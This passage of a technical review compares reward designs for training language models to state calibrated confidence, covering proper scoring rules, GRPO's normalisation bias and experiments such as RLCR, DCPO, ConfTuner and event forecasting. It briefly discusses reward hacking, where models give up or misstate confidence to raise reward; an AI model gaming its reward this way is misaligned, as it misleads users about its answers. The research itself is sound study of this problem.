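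Hacking seems to depend on the data and the model's size. The choice of test may also explain part of the difference from the later results. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with all the necessary paragraphs, so their test would not detect a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing. The test can't explain the whole difference, though, because the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 20% even on easy questions.

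Replying "Unknown" when confidence is below 50% is the right policy for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. But the Brier reward with weight 2 trains the model to follow this policy even though nobody chose it, so a user who would have wanted a guess labelled as 40% confident no longer gets one. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should guess with low confidence or answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence.

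A developer who wants to keep the log score can reduce its weight and limit the confidence range. With weight k, a right answer earns 1 + k ln[p/(1 − p)] more than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence p. This difference is positive when p exceeds 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). Tan and colleagues used k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which makes this threshold 1/203, or about 0.5%. If stated confidence is also clipped to between 1/203 and 202/203, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one with the same confidence. The resulting reward is the log reward of Wu and colleagues with ε = 1/203, apart from a constant. With this weight, accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the correctness-only model's in every row of the table.

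Clipping isn't enough if the weight stays at 1. At that weight the gap is negative up to p = 27%, so clipping would have to rule out every confidence below 27%. With a limit of 0.1%, giving up would lose only 0.001, while honestly answering a question with a 40% chance of success would lose 0.27 on average.

### Rules that tolerate one kind of error more than the other

Rewards that pass the test still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered a series of them, from those that penalise overconfidence lightly to those that penalise underconfidence lightly. The table uses their formulas to show the expected reward lost by stating 50% or 90% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

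| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Brier weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

All of these rewards except the correctness-only one are strictly proper, so a model that fully maximised any of the proper ones would state 70%. The differences between them matter when training stops early or the model can't exactly represent its chances of being right. Tan and colleagues suggest that these differences could help a developer trade accuracy against calibration.

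In the experiments, average confidence mostly followed the predicted order. On BigMath, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident and the Overconfidence-1000 model was only slightly less so, while Brier weight 1 and the hybrid produced good calibration. The Overconfidence-1000 result is expected with losses as small as 0.004, since the reward is barely higher for honest confidence than for exaggerated confidence. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its many badly formatted responses.

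They describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to correctness-only training, but the hybrid did much worse on DeepMath. It scored 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53%, 39% and 42%. Giving up is never the better choice under the hybrid, so the drop must have another cause. One possible cause is a weak incentive to improve. At p = 0.4, the slope of W is 1 for correctness only, 0.8 for Brier weight 1 and 0.51 for the hybrid. The hybrid's slope falls further at lower p, so it may give the model little reason to improve on hard problems.

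### How GRPO turns a proper reward into an improper one

GRPO, the most common algorithm for training reasoning models, reinforces responses whose reward is above their group's average. It usually also divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The division is meant to keep updates a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards. With a correctness-only reward and a fixed right answer, the division changes how strongly a question affects the model but not which response training favours. Probability forecasts are different because the same forecast may earn different rewards as the outcome varies from case to case.

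Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model forecasts 70% in half its responses and 90% in the other half. Under the log score, the two forecasts compare as follows.

| Outcome | Frequency | Lead of 90% over 70% | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.15 | 0.8 |

Before division by the standard deviation, the forecast of 90% has the lower average reward, because its rare losses are much larger than its frequent gains. With two forecasts in equal numbers, the standard deviation is always half the distance between their rewards, so the division turns every difference into 2 or −2. Only how often each forecast gets the higher reward then matters, and 90% gets it seven times out of ten. By the same reasoning, 99% would then beat 90%.

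Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed this bias for larger groups. Subtracting the average is harmless, since it only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an approximate update of

p [f(q) − average f]/σ₁ + (1 − p) [g(q) − average g]/σ₀,

where f and g are now the rewards when the event does and doesn't happen, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the group's rewards in the two cases. Once most forecasts are above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

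The size of the effect is easy to work out when the forecasts cluster closely around some value q. Properness requires q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0, so a small change in the forecast moves g more than f by a factor of q/(1 − q). The standard deviations have the same ratio. The division therefore multiplies the odds that training aims for by q/(1 − q):

odds aimed for = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts cluster there, the target odds become 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps moving towards certainty. This applies to any smooth, strictly proper rule, so replacing the log score with the Brier score doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they calculated the bias for the Brier score.

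They then compared four algorithms on two tasks. The first had 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the log score. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether lowering one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells, and real experiments provided the outcomes.

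| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a prediction from a second network. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation in these experiments. Standard GRPO, which does, learned to state 99% for every artificial category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Removing only this division restored calibration in both tasks, which is strong evidence that the division caused the miscalibration.

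Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, since it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The reward on validation data for the gene task, however, began to fall early in the GRPO run, and Bereket and Leskovec continued the run to see where it would end up.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to forecasts with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

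true probability / standard deviation of the reward for that outcome,

apart from a small constant in the denominator. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the rewards vary half as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. If they vary twice as much, it becomes 33%, 40% and 27%. The bias can therefore sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. When Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast news events, the division worsened its probability scores but left the accuracy of its top choice largely unchanged.

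These tasks ask only for a probability, so every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model also chooses an answer, a group can contain both right and wrong responses, and the analysis doesn't apply exactly. It still applies when the model always gives the same answer to a question and only its stated confidence varies.

Damani and colleagues trained RLCR without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of rewards, following earlier work on forecasting. They thought this might help the model learn from examples with extreme miscalibration. Tan and colleagues also left out the division, so neither set of results shows how well the same rewards work with standard GRPO. A developer who adds a Brier term to an existing training setup should check whether it normalises rewards.

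### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combined rewards have a more fundamental problem. They claim that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions whenever a model is overconfident.

The proof compares the model's average confidence over all its responses to a question with its accuracy on that question. It assumes that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under this assumption, making right responses more likely raises average confidence, but an overconfident model's average confidence needs to fall.

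Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with 95% confidence, and half are wrong, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from the wrong responses to the right ones, average confidence rises to 91%, as the argument predicts. But accuracy rises to 60%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. The proof omits this effect because it holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration gradient. In general, average confidence rises by the gain in accuracy times the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so this kind of improvement never widens an overconfident model's gap.

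The proof does identify a bad way to reduce confidence. Moving ten points of probability from the right response to the wrong one would lower average confidence to 89%, but accuracy would fall to 40% and the gap between them would grow to 49 points. RLCR doesn't reward this, because it scores each response against its own result. The right response gets a reward of 0.998 and the wrong one gets −0.72, so training favours the right one. The model can also increase its reward by stating lower confidence in its wrong answers, without changing any answer.

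The gradients therefore need not conflict, but a combined reward may still reduce accuracy in practice. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness-only reward and with RLCR. The table shows both models' accuracy when they also had to state their confidence.

| Test | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
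| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the drop on AIME 2024, but RLCR was more accurate on three of the five tests and less than a point worse on average. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of seven points is about two problems. The results do fit RLCR's reward, which gives a stronger incentive to improve than a correctness-only reward only when p is above 50%. RLCR did better on the three tests where accuracy was above 50% and worse on the other two.

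Results on programming tests fit this explanation less well. RLCR was about five points less accurate than the correctness-only model on one version of LiveCodeBench and three points less accurate on another, where both models solved fewer than a third of the problems. But it was also about one point less accurate on HumanEval+, where both solved over 90%.

Accuracy fell less in other experiments. Damani and colleagues reported a drop of less than one point on both HotpotQA and mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that the same reward lowered accuracy by one to two points on DeepMath and made little difference on HotpotQA-Modified. Together, these results suggest that a well-chosen combined reward usually lowers accuracy only slightly, though the loss may be larger on problems the model mostly gets wrong.

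Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, which separates the two rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness alone determines the update to everything before the marker, and a confidence reward determines the update to the stated confidence after it. This removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also removed that incentive, by holding the answer fixed, but DCPO trains the answer and the confidence at the same time.

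DCPO's confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the response's own correctness (1 or 0) with the fraction of correct responses in its group. The group fraction is less noisy, and the individual result helps the model distinguish its correct responses from its incorrect ones.

Tan and colleagues point out that this reward isn't proper. Suppose 70% of the responses to a question are right, the model can't tell which, and each response's target is the average of that 70% and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The target is then 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones. The average absolute distance to the targets is smallest at their median, so the model does best by stating 85% every time. With squared distance, it would do best by stating their mean, which is the correct 70%.

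DCPO nevertheless worked well in the mathematics experiments. Its average accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The model trained only on correctness had an accuracy of 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so DCPO added a usable confidence estimate without losing accuracy. When the correctness-only model did state its confidence, its ECE was 0.372. Removing the separation from DCPO reduced accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Using only the group share as the target barely changed accuracy, at 60.5%, but raised ECE to 0.209.

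The comparison with RLCR may depend on how Ma and colleagues implemented it. They report that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards extreme values, whereas in the original RLCR experiments stated confidence covered the whole range. Dividing by the standard deviation tends to produce extreme values. Ma and colleagues define GRPO with that division, so if their version of RLCR kept it, some of RLCR's disadvantage came from the algorithm rather than the combined reward.

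Damani and colleagues also tried separating the two goals, with less success. Starting from their correctness-only model, they applied the Brier score only to the analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence. This prevented the collapse to zero accuracy, and 62.0% of answers were right, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-only model may have been a poor starting point, perhaps because its responses had become less varied, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. DCPO trains both skills from the start, which could explain why separation worked better there. A direct test would compare joint and separate updates using the same proper reward, the same starting model and no division by the standard deviation.

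## What training on scoring rewards has achieved

A reward can remove a model's incentive to misreport its confidence, but whether the model learns to state good probabilities still depends on the data, the network and the length of training. Experiments since 2025 have mostly succeeded on the kind of question used in training, and less often on other kinds.

### RLCR and separate confidence classifiers

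Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions as their correctness-only model, grading answers by exact string match. The RLCR model answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, close to the correctness-only model's 63.0%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was much lower, at 0.03 compared with 0.37.

A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to estimate the probability that an answer is right, given the question and the first model's solution. Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers, each starting from a full copy of Qwen2.5-7B. They used the log score for one and the Brier score for the other, so this approach relies on proper scoring rules, as RLCR does. They also tried a linear probe, which needs much less compute and calculates a probability from the answering model's internal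 activations.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other tasks | AUROC, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only model, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, log score | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
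| RLCR model, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was only slightly better than the classifiers, but it needs one large model instead of two. On the other tasks, its ECE was close to that of the log-score classifier, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

The advantage was less clear after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's AUROC rose to 0.78 and its ECE fell to 0.08 with a short warm-up, in which the model learned from 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. But accuracy on non-mathematical tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew.

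Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's calibration carries over to new tasks better than a classifier's. The model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer.

When the trained RLCR model was told to skip its written analysis and state its confidence straight after the answer, its responses on HotpotQA shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. On new tasks, ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the log-score classifier's 0.24, so the analysis seems to account for RLCR's small lead there. Most of the improvement over correctness-only training remained without the analysis, so a developer who needs short responses can leave it out.

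### Confidence across several answers

Stated confidence can also help combine several responses to the same question. Suppose three responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia, each with 20% confidence, and two name Canberra, each with 70%. A majority vote picks Sydney, but if each vote is weighted by its confidence, Canberra wins by 1.4 to 0.6. Damani and colleagues found that this weighted vote was more accurate, on average over seven datasets, than a majority vote, the single most confident response, or a vote weighted by the probability of each response's text.

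Repeating only the uncertainty analysis helped less. Repeated analyses of the same answer usually produced similar confidence figures, so averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

The RLCR model was less consistent across different answers. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 100%. A model that gives Canberra 70% as the capital of Australia in one response and Sydney 60% in another must be overconfident about at least one of them, and a researcher can detect this without knowing the capital. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 100%, but by less than those of the model rewarded only for correctness.

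RLCR scores each response separately, so the model never has to divide its confidence among competing answers. Puri and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. When only one answer can be right, an extra penalty discourages confidences that add up to more than 100%.

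They compared this model with an ordinary RLCR model that answered each question three times. The tasks were medical diagnosis from a short description of symptoms (DDXPlus), HotpotQA questions with at least one necessary paragraph missing, and small programming problems (MBPP).

| Task | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one chosen answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
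| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

The first figure in each pair is for three separate responses, and the second is for three answers in one response. Listing the answers together covered more of the correct ones with less than half the compute. In diagnosis, however, the first answer on the list was right much less often than a single answer from the ordinary model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so training doesn't favor putting the best one first.

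Puri and colleagues report that this training also improved the calibration of whole sets, meaning the match between the combined confidence in a set and how often the set contains a right answer. However, the model may have treated the individual figures as shares of a total rather than as separate probabilities. In their published example, it gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which add up to exactly 100%, although several diagnoses in this dataset can count as correct for the same patient.

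### Confidence trained on fixed answers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues got similar improvements by applying the log score to a fixed answer, without trying to make the answers better. They trained a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA for seven days on one GPU. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, while the stated confidence changed as follows:

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
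| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Answer frequency | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Before training, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 8 or more out of 10, even though its token probabilities and answer frequencies already helped predict which answers were right. After training, its stated confidence was more informative than either signal, and producing it took only a few extra tokens.

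The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but ECE didn't always fall as far. It dropped from 0.28 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.36 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. All four had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91, so relabelling the confidence figures could probably remove most of the Qwen models' remaining calibration error.

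The TriviaQA-trained Llama model then answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without further training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE also rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. The trained model got 71.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so if it had claimed certainty every time, its ECE would have been 0.284. Its actual ECE was higher than that, so it must have been underconfident on at least some answers.

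Questions with several correct answers gave mixed results too. On QAMPARI, a dataset of such questions, ECE was 0.53 before training. Training on QAMPARI reduced it to 0.08 or 0.11, depending on the table in the paper. The model trained only on single-answer trivia reached 0.18.

ConfTuner takes much less compute. It applies a Brier loss to the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence figures. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response each, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives ECE before and after training, and its last column is an average of the published results on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA.

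| Model | HotpotQA | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

The same strictly proper loss produced excellent calibration in one model but left another badly overconfident on the task it was trained on. Li and colleagues caution that a proper rule only sets the right goal, and that the result also depends on data quality, network design and how training proceeds.

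The training also improved how the models expressed confidence in forms other than percentages. Without further training, their ratings of high, medium or low confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than the original models' ratings did. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in ordinary sentences, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". They had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, translate such phrases into percentages. The resulting ECE averaged 0.15 over the five datasets, compared with 0.11 for the percentages the trained model stated itself and 0.19 for the original model's phrases.

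ConfTuner also trained a Llama model to judge GPT-4o's answers, which is useful when a developer can't retrain the larger model. The Llama model's ECE on those answers averaged 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. In another experiment, the small model answered first and passed its 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. Choosing which answers to revise by the ConfTuner-trained model's confidence instead of the original model's improved accuracy after revision by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA.

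### A small model beside frontier models

Wu and colleagues first tried putting confidence thresholds in the prompt. When that failed, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 17,000 mathematics problems to state its confidence, and compared it with much larger commercial models. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems with whole-number answers that a program could check.

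| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Right decisions at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 34% |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 39% |
| Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 78% |
| Log reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 77% |
| PPO critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 55% |
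| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 72% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which a system would show a right answer or withhold a wrong one, assuming it shows an answer only when its confidence is at least 50%. The small model scored higher than GPT-5 on this measure, although it solved far fewer problems. But the small model would have scored about 60% by withholding every answer, and GPT-5 would have scored 68% by showing every answer.

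Wu and colleagues consider AUROC a fair way to compare weak and strong models because it doesn't depend directly on accuracy. But one model's mistakes may be easier to notice than the other's. A small model fails many problems that are obviously too hard for it, while a strong model's mistakes are more likely to come from solutions that look sound. The results show that the trained model was good at recognising its own failures on these problems, but they are weaker evidence that it was better than GPT-5 at judging uncertainty in general.

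The trained model did much worse on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. It answered 5.8% of questions correctly, and its smoothed ECE of 0.459 implies an average stated confidence of about 52%. Training had still greatly reduced the ECE, from 0.821, and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. The final ECE was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok 4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098, although Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration as on par with that of both Gemini and Grok.

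The PPO critic, which predicts the reward, had the best calibration on BeyondAIME, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.665. Like the separate classifiers Damani and colleagues trained, it worked well on familiar problems but transferred worse than the answering model's stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues trained a model's confidence in each step of a solution from the final result alone, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. If a ten-step solution has 80% confidence at every step, multiplying them gives about 11% for the whole solution. That can be a reasonable estimate for a doubtful solution, even though 80% is too high for a faulty step. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the model has to state about 11% for at least one step to give the whole solution the same confidence.

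GPT-5 then judged the individual steps. The model trained with the lowest confidence figure had an AUROC of 0.79 for steps, compared with 0.62 before training and 0.74 when it was trained with the product of the figures. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.258. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower smoothed ECE of 0.130, mainly because 89% of its steps were right. Its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

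### An independent comparison and a new variant

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared a variant of their own with RLCR and the step-by-step method of Wu and colleagues. They retrained models with both methods, so their results are also a partial independent check on the earlier claims. They trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematics datasets and six others. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

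| Reward | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Step confidences | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

All three confidence rewards greatly reduced calibration error, including on unfamiliar tasks. But on those tasks the models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which means that much of the improvement came from stating lower confidence for all answers. Qwen3-8B's confidence distinguished them better, with an AUROC of 0.66 after RLCR and 0.69 after RL-ARC, but its AUROC was already 0.65 before training.

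They also repeated the HotpotQA training with RLCR. ECE was 0.07 on the training task and 0.20 on others, close to the 0.03 and 0.21 that Damani and colleagues reported. AUROC was only 0.57 in both cases, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 in the original. Some of this difference may come from the choice of test questions, but the gain in calibration looks easier to reproduce than the gain in AUROC.

The drop in accuracy with RLCR was also larger here, at about two points on mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached 52.1% accuracy on mathematics with RLCR and 59.5% with the correctness-only reward.

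RL-ARC asks the model for a second figure, r, which is its confidence that its reasoning is sound, alongside its confidence q in the answer. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − a(q − r)²,
wrong answer: −q² − b r²,

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. Lee and Lee intend this to make the model state high confidence only when both the answer and the reasoning behind it are good.

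Adding both penalties makes the reward improper. Suppose a and b are both 1 and the answer has a chance p of being right. Setting the derivatives of the average reward to zero gives r = pq and

q = p / [1 + p(1 − p)].

At p = 0.7, a model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 58%. The reward therefore favours underconfidence, which can lower ECE on unfamiliar tasks where models tend to be overconfident.

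This bias can't be the whole explanation, because it disappears if either penalty is removed. With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on the other tasks was 0.15, slightly better than with both. With only the penalty for disagreement between the two figures, it was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's 0.20. The improvement in calibration therefore came from the penalty on r after wrong answers. If that penalty acts alone, a model that maximises its reward should always state zero confidence in its reasoning. Learning to do this may have improved calibration by also lowering the confidence the model stated in its answers. The disagreement penalty did help accuracy, which rose from 46.0% with neither penalty to 47.5% with that penalty alone.

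### Forecasting real events

Scoring rules suit questions about future events better than they suit trivia, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the forecaster states a probability. Training on such questions requires events whose outcomes are known now but were unknown to the model, and a way to stop the model from looking up those outcomes.

Ye and colleagues solved this in AlphaBet by replaying past news. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025 that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. The training questions covered 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site. The forecast dates ran from August 2025 to February 2026, after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in pretraining.

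Each question lists the possible outcomes and the criterion for deciding which one occurred.

1. The model searches an archive of news articles, which returns only those available by that date.
2. It reads the articles it selects and can run short programs, for example to calculate how often similar events have happened.
3. It states a probability for every outcome.
4. The reward is minus the Brier score, summed over all the outcomes, with small penalties for badly formatted responses.

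The model forecast most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 training tasks. Each forecast for an event is scored separately against the same eventual outcome. The scoring rule remains proper as long as no article reveals the outcome early.

A forecaster can lose points by missing relevant evidence or by misjudging the evidence it has found. Ye and colleagues prove that, under a proper score, the expected loss relative to an ideal forecaster is the sum of these two parts. Suppose that the full news archive would support a probability of 80% for half of a group of events and 40% for the other half. The articles the model reads don't separate the two halves, so they support 60% for every event, but the model states 90%. With the Brier score for a single yes-or-no event, the missing evidence costs

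½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04,

and the misjudgement costs (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Together they make up the average squared distance of 0.13 between the stated 90% and the probabilities the full archive supports.

Ye and colleagues tested the model on 230 events from March to May 2026, with 797 forecasts in total, and on 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. The larger models in the table used the same search tools. The last column compares the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome on the 230 events with the probability the crowd gave it, and is calculated from the average difference in log scores.

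| Forecaster | Brier, 230 events | Brier, FutureX | Probability of the outcome, relative to the crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 0.680 | 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.731 | 0.612 | 48% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 | 60% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.653 | 0.556 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.514 | 59% |
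| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 | 69% |

Before training, the model's log score was no better than that of equal probabilities, although it picked the right outcome more often than chance. After training, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 230 events, where their 95% confidence intervals almost coincide, but not on FutureX. Both models remained well behind the crowd.

The improvement came mainly from better judgement of the evidence. Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from them without searching. With the original articles, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.702 to 0.642. Switching to the articles the trained model found improved it only slightly more, to 0.628. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did slightly better with those articles, so the trained model had found evidence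 useful to other forecasters too.

Training on several dates per event instead of one helped early forecasts most. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same computing budget for each training step, but the version with several dates saw almost four times as many different situations, so the comparison doesn't show whether revisiting the same event is better than adding new events. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next brought no further gain, perhaps because notes earned no reward for improving later forecasts.

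Other researchers, including Turtel and colleagues in 2025, had already trained models on event outcomes. According to Ye and colleagues, these earlier methods usually gave the model a prepared set of articles for a single date. One of them, OpenForecaster, improved GLM-4.5-Air's score on FutureX to 0.583 but worsened it on the 230 events to 0.765. When it had to find its own evidence, the trained model searched and read less, making about 8 tool calls per forecast compared with the original's 12. Another method, which improved the forecasting procedure without training, reached 0.671 on the 230 events, so better prompting and tools can provide some of the same benefit.

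### Beyond the training task

The table lists the question-answering experiments that report Brier scores both for questions like those in training and for other kinds. A model that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

| Training | Brier, similar questions | Brier, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR on maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.28 |
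| RLCR on maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and Lee) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RLCR on maths, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| RL-ARC on maths, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Brier reward on maths, Qwen3-4B (Wu and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Four of the six models would have scored better on unfamiliar questions by stating 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25 (lower is better). All six still scored much better than models trained only for correctness, which often score near 0.5 on such questions. Confidence that scores above 0.25 can still rank answers usefully, but a developer would need some marked answers from the new task to find out how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

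The two studies that trained on both HotpotQA and mathematics suggest that the training questions affect how well calibration transfers. HotpotQA with missing paragraphs includes many questions whose answers the model can't know, and calibration learned from it transferred at least as well as calibration learned from mathematics. Neither study tested whether calibration learned from a broad mixture of tasks would transfer even better.

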